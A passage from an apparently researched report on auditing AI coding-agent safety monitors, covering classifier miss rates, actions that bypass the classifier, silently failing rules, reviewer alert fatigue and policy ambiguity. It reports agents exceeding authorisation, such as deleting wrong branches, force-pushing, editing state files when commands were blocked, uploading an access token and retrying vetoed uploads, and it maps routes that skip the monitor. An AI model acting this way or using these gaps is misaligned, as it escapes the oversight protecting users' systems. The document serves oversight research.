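The 17% rests on only about nine misses. Four times as many cases would narrow the interval to roughly 12% to 23%. The interval also doesn't account for how Anthropic found the cases. They came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample excludes any overeager action that nobody noticed. If the classifier also has more trouble detecting those actions, as the tester experiment suggests, the true miss rate in March was higher than 17%.

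The 17% figure also does not apply to the present monitor, which runs on a newer model and has more information about the repository. Running this monitor on the same 52 actions, and on any that Anthropic has collected since, would be the most informative update.

### Actions the monitor never checks

Rules and allowlists approve many actions before a monitor sees them, so a monitor can do very well on its tests while harmful actions get through without reaching it. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in a deliberately difficult test of auto mode. They wrote 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs on a cluster, restarting services and clearing out stored files. The requests varied in how precisely they named the target, how many things they could affect and whether those things were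 in production.

Each request came with a list of what the agent was allowed to change. In one request, the user asks to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a cluster that also holds similarly named jobs. The agent is authorised to cancel only the user's own job for that ticket. Ji and colleagues ran the requests in isolated containers with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, and extracted 253 actions that changed something. Another model, Claude Opus, compared each action with the list for that request. A person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44.

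| Route | Unauthorised actions | Blocked | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| File edits inside the project, which skip the classifier | 51 | 0 | 51 (100%) |
| Actions that the classifier checked | 91 | 27 | 64 (70%) |
| All | 142 | 27 | 115 (81%) |

The 81% miss rate (with an interval of 74% to 87%) therefore combines two failures. The classifier did not check the 51 file edits, which made up 36% of the unauthorised actions, so even a perfect classifier would have missed them. Among the actions it did check, it allowed 64 that it should have blocked and blocked 22 of the 69 authorised ones. The veto log from this experiment would have contained 49 vetoes, of which 27 were right. That precision of 55% is respectable, but the log would not have shown the 115 misses.

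Most of the file edits happened because the containers were designed with files that recorded the state of the jobs, services and stored objects. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for changing these, it edited the files directly. This accounted for 49 of the 78 misses in the task of clearing out stored files. At many companies, editing a list of jobs in a project folder wouldn't cancel anything on the cluster. But some teams define their servers and permissions in project files, so an edit can change those servers and permissions once someone applies it.

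Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81% with Anthropic's 17%. They deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets side by side, so more than half of the actions in their test were unauthorised, while such actions are rare in ordinary work. The classifier also couldn't read the output of the agent's commands, which might have shown whose job the agent was about to cancel. The team ran each request once, in April, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier. The exemption for file edits remained in a recent version, Claude Code 2.1.288. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), an October paper that tested that version, notes that file operations already allowed inside the working directory skip the classifier.

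Users' own permission rules create another gap besides file edits. Anthropic reports that by June, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules, such as those that allow any Python script, but leaves narrower ones in force. Anthropic calls its list of suspended rules a best effort that will inevitably be incomplete. Claude Code also merges developers' personal exceptions with their organisation's block rules, so an exception can cancel an ordinary block rule, though not one in the strictest category. In June, users also started a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks switched off.

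Auditors should draw their random sample from everything the agents did, grouped by the route each action took, and not only from the classifier's approvals. Sending a seeded test action straight to the classifier shows how the classifier judges it, but not whether the action would have reached the classifier in normal use. At least some seeded cases should therefore start where the agents' own actions start, in a disposable environment, and pass through the same rules.

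### When a monitor stops firing

A rule can stop working without anyone noticing. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman et al., 2016) describes alerts that failed at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One alert reminded doctors to test the thyroid function of patients who had taken the heart drug amiodarone for at least a year. In November 2009, someone changed the drug's internal code from 40 to 7099 in another part of the system, and nobody updated the alert.

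The alert failed gradually, as existing patients stopped the drug and new ones started. It still worked for patients already on the drug because they kept the old code, and new patients wouldn't have triggered it for a year anyway. Wright discovered the fault by chance in February 2013, when the alert failed to appear during a demonstration. By then it had fired 23,519 times, compared with an expected 33,293.

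After that, the team plotted the daily count for each of the hospital's 201 active alerts. A reminder to test two-year-olds for lead stood out immediately, because it had stopped in 2009 and restarted in 2011. Someone had apparently added conditions on the patient's sex and smoking status by accident and left their values blank, so the rule could never be true. Over 850 days, an estimated 176,708 reminders failed to appear, though several could be for the same child. The matching reminders for children aged one, three and four continued as usual, so a chart of the hospital's total would hardly have shown the gap.

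By contrast, when a software upgrade caused the system to recommend mammograms for a baby boy, users reported it immediately. Of 29 hospital information officers who answered the team's survey, 24 had learned of malfunctions from users, and only 6 from reviewing reports of how their alerts performed. The survey wasn't representative, but relying on users is worrying when the fault is a missing alert, since few people complain about a warning they never received. In *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018) found similar patterns at other organisations, including problems after changes to codes and software upgrades.

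Agent monitors could fail in both of the ways seen in Boston. By default, Claude Code's classifier treats any server with "prod" or "production" in its name as sensitive, but if an organisation lists its sensitive servers, the list replaces that general rule. A company that later moves to new servers and forgets to update the list could lose the protection, much as the hospital did when the drug code changed. An administrator can also disable rules by accident, because a custom list of block rules replaces all the built-in rules in that category unless it includes the marker that keeps them. Comparing the rules in effect before and after each change would catch the discarded rules but not the outdated server list, because the rules stay the same when the servers change.

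To catch both, a team can set an alarm for unexpected drops in vetoes. Wright and colleagues estimated the expected number of alerts per day from periods when the alert was working, allowing for long-term growth and quieter weekends. A monitor team could do the same for each rule, using vetoes per thousand actions so that a quiet holiday doesn't look like a fault. The baseline should come from a period when the team knows the rule worked. If the baseline is just an average of the last few weeks, it will fall along with a slow decline like that of the amiodarone alert, and the alarm will never go off.

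If a rule normally produces λ vetoes in some period, and vetoes occur independently, the chance of seeing none in that period is e^−λ. This chance falls below one in a thousand over the time the rule normally takes to produce seven vetoes. That is two and a half days for a rule with 20 vetoes a week and seven weeks for a rule with one a week. For a rule that fires twice a year, it is three and a half years, which is too long to be useful. Rules that rarely fire often guard against the worst harms, so the team should test them with a seeded case every day or after every change.

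Such alarms needn't be a burden. Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues, in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, looked for anomalies in five years of data on 226 alert rules. They used expert inspection of charts and statistical process control, which flags counts outside the normal range of variation. They found 21 candidate anomalies in 8,300 alert-months (one alert-month is one rule observed for one month). At that rate, a team with 40 rules would investigate about one case every ten months. Monitors that change more often than hospital software would probably produce more.

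A drop in vetoes can also be good news. The agent's new model may propose fewer risky actions, or the written policy may now permit something it used to forbid, as happened with pushes to a project's main branch. The team can check by running the current monitor on saved actions that it rightly vetoed in the past. If it still blocks them, the agents or their work have probably changed. If it allows them and the policy hasn't changed, the monitor has become weaker.

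### Tracing a harm back to the monitor

When someone discovers damage, auditors should work backwards to the monitor's decision. If a developer finds that a branch has vanished from the server, the auditor first looks for the command that deleted it, searching by branch name because the command could have taken many forms. The log may show that the monitor judged the deletion and allowed it, which is an ordinary missed harm. But a fixed rule may have approved the command first, the user may have overridden a veto, or the agent may have reached the same result another way after a veto. If the log has no entry, either the action bypassed the monitor or a person did it.

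A team that records every harmful action that gets through as "the monitor missed it" will spend its time improving the classifier when the fault may lie elsewhere. The auditor should also check whether the policy in force at the time required a block. Anthropic keeps an internal log of agent misbehaviour, including a case where an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to a compute cluster and attempts to change the structure of a production database. Incidents like these make good seeded cases because they actually happened.

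Anthropic also searched for harm on a larger scale, using a model to grade the harm in sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. Among the flagged sessions, 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. The comparison favours auto mode, although people who choose it may do different work. Neither percentage is a miss rate, because the analysis covered only flagged sessions and counted those that contained harm, without counting the harmful actions that auto mode had stopped.

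Recorded incidents also include only harm that somebody noticed. People notice a deleted database within minutes, but a confidential file on a public site may go unnoticed for years. Auditors can reduce this bias by starting from records that other systems keep, such as the code server's list of deleted branches or the cloud provider's list of newly public files. They can take a random sample of those events every month, trace each one to a person or an agent, and check whether the monitor had a chance to stop it.

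## Why do reviewers stop paying attention, and what helps?

All of these checks end with a person reading several hundred similar cases, and after a while some reviewers stop taking them in. This is usually called alert fatigue. People who get many alerts, most of them unimportant, respond less carefully to all of them, including the important ones.

In 2013, attackers broke into the network of the American retailer Target and installed malware to steal customers' card details. A new $1.6 million detection system spotted the malware, as Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic recount in *99% False Positives* (2022). A security team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The system could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had switched that function off.

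To reduce fatigue, a team first needs a way to measure it. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, propose three measures: the share of alerts that nobody investigates, the share of harmless alerts that analysts label malicious, and the drop in analysts' accuracy since the start of a shift. By their definition, a team has alert fatigue if any of these exceeds a limit the team has set. But a team that is too small can leave many alerts uninvestigated even when nobody is tired. The drop in accuracy is closest to what people usually mean by fatigue, but a team can measure it only on cases whose right answers it already knows.

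Reviewers' accuracy can fall for several reasons, which would leave different traces in a veto audit.

| Cause | Likely trace in the review records |
|---|---|
| Too many cases | Reviewers spend less time on each case, and unread ones pile up |
| Too few real ones | Reviewers overlook the odd harmful action among hundreds of harmless ones, even with plenty of time |
| Repetition | Reviewers repeat their last answer when the same rule fires again, although the facts have changed |
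| Trust in the monitor's stated reason | Mistakes cluster where the reason is wrong but reads well |

### Alarms that are right and don't matter

Security operations centres, where analysts watch an organisation's computers for attacks, have had this problem for decades. Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 more from seven centres. One lead analyst estimated that 99% of alarms were false positives, "but we still have to look at them".

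That was one person's estimate, and the interviews showed that "false positive" was a misleading name for most of these alarms. Many were what analysts call benign triggers, where a rule correctly matches an event that the organisation has a legitimate reason to allow. For example, a rule that detects outdated versions of Java fires constantly at companies that know they run old Java and have decided to keep using it. Other alarms came from badly written rules. One rule matched the words "drop table", a command that deletes part of a database, so it fired whenever one customer sold a drop table, apparently a piece of furniture. The analysts couldn't turn it off because it also detected real attacks.

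The force-push that the policy forbade in an earlier example is also a benign trigger, and reviewers would keep seeing cases like it no matter how accurate the monitor became.

Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, counted the alerts at one such centre, which protects a supercomputing facility at the University of Illinois. Its network monitoring tool raised 115 million alerts between 2018 and 2022, or 24,000 to 134,000 a day. Benign triggers made up 49% of them and failed attacks at least 27%. Only 0.01% had anything to do with a successful attack. The centre had nine staff. If they had split 24,000 alerts evenly, each would have had one every 11 seconds of an eight-hour shift. (Since 2020 an automatic system has dealt with some of them.)

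Analysts met real attacks even less often than the 0.01% suggests. It comes to about 11,600 alerts, but the centre recorded only 11 successful attacks in the period, or roughly one every five months. A single attack can set off many alerts, as when an intruder who got into a database server in November 2021 set off 1,069 of a single type. More attention wouldn't have caught every attack, because the network alerts could not have revealed 4 of the 11.

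Yang and colleagues studied one research facility with an unusually open network, so a company's figures could look quite different. Like most researchers in this field, they measured the alerts rather than the analysts' attention. Only a few of the 87 core studies in the survey by Ndichu and colleagues tested anything in a working security centre. The closest earlier survey, by Tariq and colleagues in 2025, sorts the remedies by whether they automate the analyst's work, assist with it or share it, regardless of whether anyone has shown that they help.

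### Repeated reminders in hospitals

Medicine has better records of what people do with alerts. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 warnings. An older review found override rates from 49% to 96% across its studies. A high override rate can't measure inattention by itself because, as the Saudi alerts showed, most of the warnings may simply have been wrong for the patient.

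In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied why clinicians stop responding to alerts. They analysed about 1.3 million reminders (for vaccines, cancer screening and so on) and 326,000 drug warnings sent to 112 clinicians in and around New York. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

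Each additional reminder a clinician received per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate. If one clinician accepted 20% of reminders, a similar colleague who received one more per visit would accept about 14%. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of a clinician's reminders that were repeats. The number of patients a clinician saw made no detectable difference.

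Some of this may be good sense rather than fatigue. A doctor who already knows that a patient refuses the flu vaccine gains nothing from reading the reminder again. The danger is that overriding becomes automatic. When clinicians had overridden the first drug warning for a patient, they overrode 99.9% of the repeats that year, compared with 58.4% when they had accepted the first one. Nobody checked how many of those repeats deserved a second look.

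People don't necessarily tire of an alert over time. Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders and found an early peak and decline in only one, for flu vaccination, which is seasonal anyway. They do cite an earlier study in which the response to an alert about clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports that doctors accepted between 60% and 66% of warnings about certain painkillers in every year from 2020 to 2024. The warnings appeared only for patients whose genes affect how the body breaks down those drugs, and there were between 232 and 612 a year. A rare and specific alert can evidently hold people's attention for years, though the comparison can't show whether rarity or specificity was responsible.

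Asking reviewers whether they feel tired isn't a reliable way to check whether they are still paying attention. In the interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one participant reported no fatigue because the alerts were so poor that nobody relied on them.

### What paid testers let through

The most direct evidence about coding agents comes from Anthropic's August study, in which paid testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands and auto mode blocked 89%. A research vendor had recruited the testers for a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what.

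Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and fatigue may not be the only reason for the drop. Testers who approve everything without reading also reach the fiftieth prompt sooner, so they may make up more of the later group.

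The initial 17% catch rate is more troubling than the decline. Fresh testers approved five out of six dangerous commands, so even if nobody had tired, the overall catch rate would have risen only from 13.6% to about 17%. Fatigue therefore doesn't explain most of the misses. The testers may have already had a habit of clicking "approve", or not understood the commands, or not cared what happened in a test environment that held none of their own work. On the other hand, knowing that someone was evaluating them might have made them more careful than usual.

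Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since the post reporting it announced that auto mode would become the default. The post doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious they were. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for sampling error to explain, but different commands or testers could easily change both numbers.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate alone shows little about whether they are paying attention, because nearly all the actions are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve even more. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which suggests that they read some things, but people reject plans for many reasons besides safety. The interviews in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than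 growing trust.

Even people who read prompts may not learn from them what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agent incidents and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, actions ran on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect, such as a script's name without its contents.

A team can't predict from this how well its auditors will do. A developer at a live prompt wants to get on with the job, and refusing slows them down. An auditor's job is to judge the action, usually with the whole session available and nobody waiting. But unlike the developer, the auditor has to work out what was asked for, and their mistakes have no immediate consequences from which they might learn to be more careful.

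Harmful actions are also much more common among vetoed actions than among allowed ones. At the base rate assumed earlier, about one veto in six would be right, which should be enough to keep a reviewer alert. In a random sample of allowed actions, only about one in 6,000 would be harmful, so auditors who read that sample are in much the same position as the testers, or a worse one.

### Fewer and better-grouped cases

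Researchers have tested only some of the remedies on people. Removing useless alerts and showing reviewers more context were each associated with measurable changes in reviewers' decisions. Risk-based alerting measurably changes the order of the queue, but nobody has measured its effect on reviewers. The evidence for workload limits is mostly self-reported. The case for rotation, seeded cases and practice without the monitor's help rests on reasoning and on the example of other professions.

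The simplest remedy is to stop showing people the same thing repeatedly. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it retired irrelevant alerts. This drop is modest, and the rate would probably have fallen somewhat even if the pharmacists read no more carefully, because they presumably overrode nearly all of the retired alerts.

*Ruling the Unruly* (2025) describes which detection rules waste analysts' time. The worst included rules that detected a proxy for the danger rather than the danger itself, rules that didn't separate successful attacks from failed ones, and rules that didn't limit how often the same alert could repeat (throttling). A security centre that applied the paper's design principles reduced its workload without losing coverage.

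For vetoes, throttling should happen in the review queue, not in the log. If an agent tried the same upload 11 times, the queue should use the shared identifier described earlier to show the reviewer one case with a count of 11. The case should also list any differences between the attempts. If the first ten uploads went to the company's own server and the eleventh to a stranger's, a summary that left out this difference could hide the only veto that mattered.

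### Risk-based alerting

Sorting the queue is a stronger version of the same idea. Risk-based alerting ranks each alert by what else has happened around it. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) reports the first systematic test of this method. The researchers gave each alert five scores between 0 and 1 and took a weighted average.

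| What raises the score | Average weight |
|---|---|
| Several different rules fired for the same machine or address within about an hour | 44% |
| Many alerts for it within about a minute | 24% |
| The rule's author rated the danger as severe | 12% |
| This type of alert is rare | 10% |
| It doesn't recur at regular intervals | 10% |

They tested the method on each of eight sets of labelled alerts, using weights derived from the other seven. On average, it ranked a true alert above a false one 92% of the time, compared with 72% for sorting by severity alone. In one set, 44 of 9,186 alerts were true. The method put 43 of them in the top tenth of the queue, whereas sorting by severity would have put about 29 there.

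The sorting also changes how often a reviewer sees a true alert. In that example, about one in 21 alerts in the top tenth was true, compared with one in 209 overall. If reviewers lose attention because true alerts are rare, this should help. But no analysts took part, and Uetz and colleagues call for studies that measure fatigue directly. They note that analysts might distrust the order and read the low-ranked alerts anyway. Seven of the eight sets also came from test environments with simulated users.

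The method also probably wouldn't work as well on vetoes. An intruder usually takes several steps, which trip several rules, but an overeager agent that deletes the wrong branches may trip one rule once, and its veto would end up at the bottom of the queue. A team that adopted the method would have to keep sampling cases from the bottom, as with the ranked queue for false vetoes.

### More context for each case

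*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of showing people more information. They asked 80 volunteers to each approve or refuse 12 agent requests, half of which were unsafe. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, and the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The request looks fine unless the reviewer knows that the agent built the file from the raw invoices.

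| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from the extra facts. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, as Hossain and colleagues acknowledge. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they read the statement or the log.

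Going by the median times, a reviewer could read about twice as many short descriptions in an hour as cases with context, and would catch slightly more unsafe requests in total (about 50 against 41). Short descriptions might therefore suit a team that only wanted to find harmful actions, but an audit that estimates error rates shouldn't rely on them, because wrong judgements bias the estimate and reading more cases doesn't remove that bias.

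The statement of consequences is only as reliable as the system that writes it. The statement was always correct in the experiment, but the tracking system behind it detected only 89% of violations when the researchers tested that system separately. A reviewer who learns to rely on the statement will probably miss the violations that the system fails to detect.

The monitor's own reason has the same weakness. Telling reviewers to be sceptical of it probably won't be enough. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, cite earlier research in which people with an imperfect aid missed problems it hadn't flagged and followed its wrong advice. Experts made the same mistakes, and neither training nor instructions prevented them. This is why the procedure described earlier hides the monitor's reason until the reviewer has answered.

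Showing a confidence score instead might not be safer, though the evidence is weak. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) reports that misleading scores lead to more missed attacks. But its "analyst" was a fixed rule that ignored any alert scored below 0.7, so the result follows from what the paper assumed about people.

### Workload limits and rotation

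Nobody has measured how many vetoes a person can review properly in one sitting. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance than those who got fewer than 10. The nurses rated their own vigilance, and busy wards may differ in other ways. The 50 prompts in Anthropic's study aren't a usable limit either, because a prompt takes seconds to review and a veto may take several minutes.

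A team can set a provisional limit and adjust it when it has data on its own reviewers. It should log cases over the limit as unreviewed, never as approved. It should also be careful about what it rewards. Alahmadi and colleagues note that some security centres assess analysts by the number of tickets they close, which gives analysts an incentive to stop reading.

There is little evidence that rotating reviewers helps. If a fresh person had replaced each of Anthropic's testers before they tired, and this had fully restored attention, reviewers would still have refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands. Rotation can also do harm. The analysts Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed stressed that judging an alarm depends on knowing the environment, and a reviewer who moves to an unfamiliar project every week will lack that knowledge. Switching between kinds of work on the same project may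 be better.

### Seeded cases for reviewers

Anthropic's study used seeded cases to test the testers. A team can test its own auditors the same way by adding vetoes and allowed actions with known answers to the review pile. This is safer than seeding a live monitor because nothing in the pile will run. Reviewers should know that the pile contains seeded cases but not which ones, and the team must remove those cases before calculating veto precision or recall.

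Seeded cases give only a rough estimate of any one reviewer's accuracy. If a reviewer gets 15 of 20 right in a month, the 95% interval for their accuracy is 53% to 89%. Pooling the results of five reviewers with the same score narrows the interval to 66% to 82%, which is precise enough to act on. To detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 75% between the first and last hours of a session, a team would need about 100 seeded cases in each of those hours.

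They are most useful for correcting the sample of allowed actions. In the earlier example, reviewers read 3,000 of 100,000 allowed actions and found no harm, so the rule of three gave an upper limit of about 100 missed harms. That limit assumes reviewers recognise every harmful action they read. If they recognise only a share s of them, the upper limit on the rate of harm among allowed actions becomes 3 ÷ (n × s), where n is the number of actions read.

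| Share of harmful actions that reviewers recognise | Most missed harms at 95% confidence | Lowest recall, with 40 right vetoes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 29% |
| 75% | 133 | 23% |
| 50% | 200 | 17% |
| 13.6% (as in the tester study) | 735 | 5% |

If reviewers were as inattentive as the testers, a clean sample of 3,000 would be almost useless. But if the seeded cases used for the correction are more obvious than real harms, s will be too high and the limit too low.

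Seeded cases could plausibly also keep people alert by making realistic problems less rare, but neither Anthropic's study nor Hossain and colleagues' tested this. In Hossain and colleagues' study, half the requests were unsafe, and volunteers refused 45% of the unsafe ones even with the short description, far more than Anthropic's testers did. But the two studies also used different requests and people, so the higher refusal rate may have other causes.

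### Cases kept for unaided judgement

A reviewer can stay alert and still lose the skill to review well. Gan and Gan model how this happens when an automated checker takes over the routine work. In a veto audit, the checker might be a second model that sorts the vetoes and suggests an answer for each.

1. Both the checker and the reviewer's own skill help to catch errors.
2. As the checker improves, extra human skill catches fewer additional errors while the checker is working.
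3. Practice costs time, so an organisation that weighs costs against benefits will pay for less of it.
4. Skill fades without practice.
5. When the checker fails, the organisation has only the skill it has kept.

In one model's numerical example, the organisation with the best checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works, and the one with the worst checker catches 86.8%. The first organisation does no routine practice. When the checkers fail, it catches 21.5% of errors and the second catches 75%. Retraining narrows the gap to six points but takes ten periods. These numbers come from assumptions, not from observing reviewers. A real organisation might also behave less rationally than the modelled one and lose skill without noticing.

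The closest real evidence comes from colonoscopy. After several centres introduced AI to help find adenomas (growths that can become cancerous), doctors working without the AI found them in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4% before. Gan and Gan caution that the study was observational, so changes in patients or effort could explain part of the fall.

Training that starts when the checker fails comes too late. Suppose reviewers lose 10% of their skill each month and new training takes effect in the fourth month. Their skill falls by 10% three times before the training helps, so the team must begin with 1 ÷ 0.9³, or 1.37 times the skill it needs. In the meantime, the team can ask reviewers to flag anything doubtful. In the model, this immediately raises detection from 21.5% to 50.6%, but reviewers also flag 20% of harmless cases instead of 5%.

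Some professions require a minimum amount of practice. American reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter to keep their active status, and airline pilots need three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. No such minimum exists for people who review vetoes. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which assumes they are still good at reviewing them.

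Each month, a team could have reviewers judge a random share of cases, with seeded cases mixed in, without a suggested answer or ranking. If accuracy falls on these unaided cases but holds steady on assisted ones, the reviewers are coming to depend on the assistant and need more unaided practice. Gan and Gan propose tracking the same people this way over time, because a single test with the assistant switched on can't show this decline.

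## Do veto logs reveal errors in the written policy?

A veto log can expose a rule that is too broad, ambiguous or missing some fact about the organisation, because such a rule produces a pattern of false vetoes. It reveals little about harms that no rule mentions, since a monitor that follows its rules will usually allow the actions that cause them.

### Telling a bad rule from a bad verdict

A team can separate specification errors from a monitor's mistakes in four steps.

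1. Group the vetoes by the rule that matched and by the action's target, such as a server, branch or folder. Count each action once, and note how many sessions and users each group covers.
2. Judge a random sample from each group, asking separately whether the policy required a block and whether a block was desirable.
3. Give each false veto to two or three careful people who don't know the verdict. They get the rules and exactly the input the monitor received, and they apply the text as written, even if the result seems silly.
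4. Show them the full record, including facts about the organisation that the monitor lacked, and ask again.

| With the monitor's input, careful readers would | With the full record, they would | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Allow the action | Allow it | The monitor misapplied the rule |
| Block it | Allow it | The policy or the monitor's input lacks a fact |
| Block it | Block it | The rule is too broad |
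| Disagree | Disagree | The rule is ambiguous |

AI models would be cheaper readers, but they may not agree with one another. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three models OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, and had them judge whether 5,000 responses complied with it. One model flagged 48% of the responses, and the other two flagged about 36% each. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa for more than two judges, was only 0.42.

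Most of the disagreements came from different readings of the text, not from carelessness. For example, one response offered a homeschooling plan that left out evolution and climate change, as the parent had asked. One model thought the omission broke the requirement of factual accuracy, while another found nothing false in the plan. A split between models can therefore help to locate ambiguous wording, but a single model's answer is a poor substitute for several careful people. (These were models from 2025, and newer ones may agree more often.)

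### One destination, many vetoes

According to Anthropic, repeated denials of the same destination usually mean that Claude Code's classifier is missing context. By default, the classifier trusts only the working directory and the servers already linked to the current repository. A company that keeps its software packages on another of its servers may see vetoes until someone lists that server as trusted. Anthropic advises administrators to describe their infrastructure as they would to a new engineer. The careful reader in step 3 is like that engineer, competent but unaware of which servers the company owns.

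Only some of these vetoes call for a new rule. Anthropic recommends listing a destination as trusted if the agent needs it throughout its work, and adding an exception for a command the user never wants to review. For a one-off action, the user can leave the policy unchanged, state the intention, and let the agent retry.

The same pattern can come from an agent that keeps trying to send a file somewhere it shouldn't. Anthropic limits consecutive vetoes in auto mode partly to guard against such agents. Forty vetoes across 30 sessions and a dozen users suggest missing context, whereas 40 in one session suggest a problem with that session. Even when the vetoes are widely spread, someone should find out who runs the destination before trusting it, because a malicious package that many developers had installed could produce the same spread.

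### One case, two verdicts

At Cursor, Gomes and McPeak ran the same test cases repeatedly and looked for flapping, their term for verdicts that change between runs. If the classifier allowed a case six times and blocked it four, the policy or prompt was usually underspecified. They tightened the classifier until its verdicts became more consistent.

A veto log rarely shows whether the monitor gives different verdicts on the same input, because the monitor normally judges each action only once. Retries don't help much, since the conversation has changed by then. To detect the inconsistency, the auditor has to run the saved input through the monitor several times. If the monitor blocks a case 40% of the time, the chance that ten runs all agree is 0.6¹⁰ + 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.6%. With three runs the chance is 28%, so the auditor could easily miss the problem. If the monitor blocks a case only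 5% of the time, even ten runs will all agree about 60% of the time.

Flapping can also mean that the model is too weak to apply a clear rule. If careful readers all apply the rule the same way, its wording probably isn't the problem.

Consistent verdicts don't prove that a rule is good, since a rule that blocked every upload would also be consistent. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The researchers judged that the refusals broke the Model Spec's instruction to present any point of view on request.

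The same limit applies to automatic rewording. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) borrows methods from American law to reduce ambiguity in rules for AI. One method repeatedly rewrites the rules so that models apply them more consistently, and the paper reports promising early results. A team using this method would still need to check that the reworded rule blocks the right actions.

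### A whole command refused for one part

Some rules block a whole command line when they should block only part of it. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) describes seven weeks of ordinary work with Claude Code on a physics program at the University of Iowa. Fixed rules, which match the text of a command without a model's judgement, denied 64 commands. In 54 of these denials, the agent had chained several commands on one line and only one part had triggered a rule, but the refusal stopped the whole line.

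In a typical case, the agent tried to delete an old build folder, configure the program and compile it, all in one line. The rule against destructive commands matched the deletion and blocked the whole line, so the program wasn't configured or compiled. The rule may also have been too broad, because a build folder usually holds only files that the next commands recreate. A rule based on what the agent was deleting, and not just on the delete command, could have allowed the whole line.

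Running only the harmless parts of a chained command would be risky. If a line switches to a temporary folder and then deletes everything there, skipping the switch but running the deletion would delete the wrong files. Anthropic's auto mode classifier also treats a chain as one action, so that an agent can't hide a dangerous command among harmless ones. A safer remedy is to tell the agent which part caused the refusal, so that it can submit the others separately.

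The 54 denials come from one researcher's project, and they would mean less if the agent chained most of its commands anyway. Roy warns that none of the counts can be used to calculate a rate. Limits on where the agent could work caused 28 denials, and the rule on destructive commands caused 26. Another five were deliberate boundary tests, which an auditor should set aside like seeded cases. Only four involved the files Roy most wanted to protect, though that count is a minimum because this category came last in the sorting.

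### Disagreement about consent

Many rules block an action "unless the user asks for it", and people can disagree about what counts as asking. When Anthropic examined the overeager actions that auto mode had missed, it found that the classifier sometimes treated approval of an earlier, similar action as consent to a new one. A careful reader of the rule could wonder whether approval of one force-push covers the next. Anthropic now specifies in its documentation that the user's message must directly and specifically describe the exact action.

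This pattern is weaker evidence of a specification error than the others. In March, the classifier's instructions already stated that "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise a batch deletion. A careful reader would probably have concluded that "Clean up the PR" doesn't authorise a force-push, so at least some of the misses look like the monitor's mistakes. Anthropic also tried changing the prompt, but every fix it tried did more harm than good.

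The evidence came from the 52 labelled actions described earlier, not from a veto log. A team that redefined consent using only its false vetoes would see only reasons to loosen the definition, so it also needs examples of harms the monitor missed.

### Angry comments about hospital alerts

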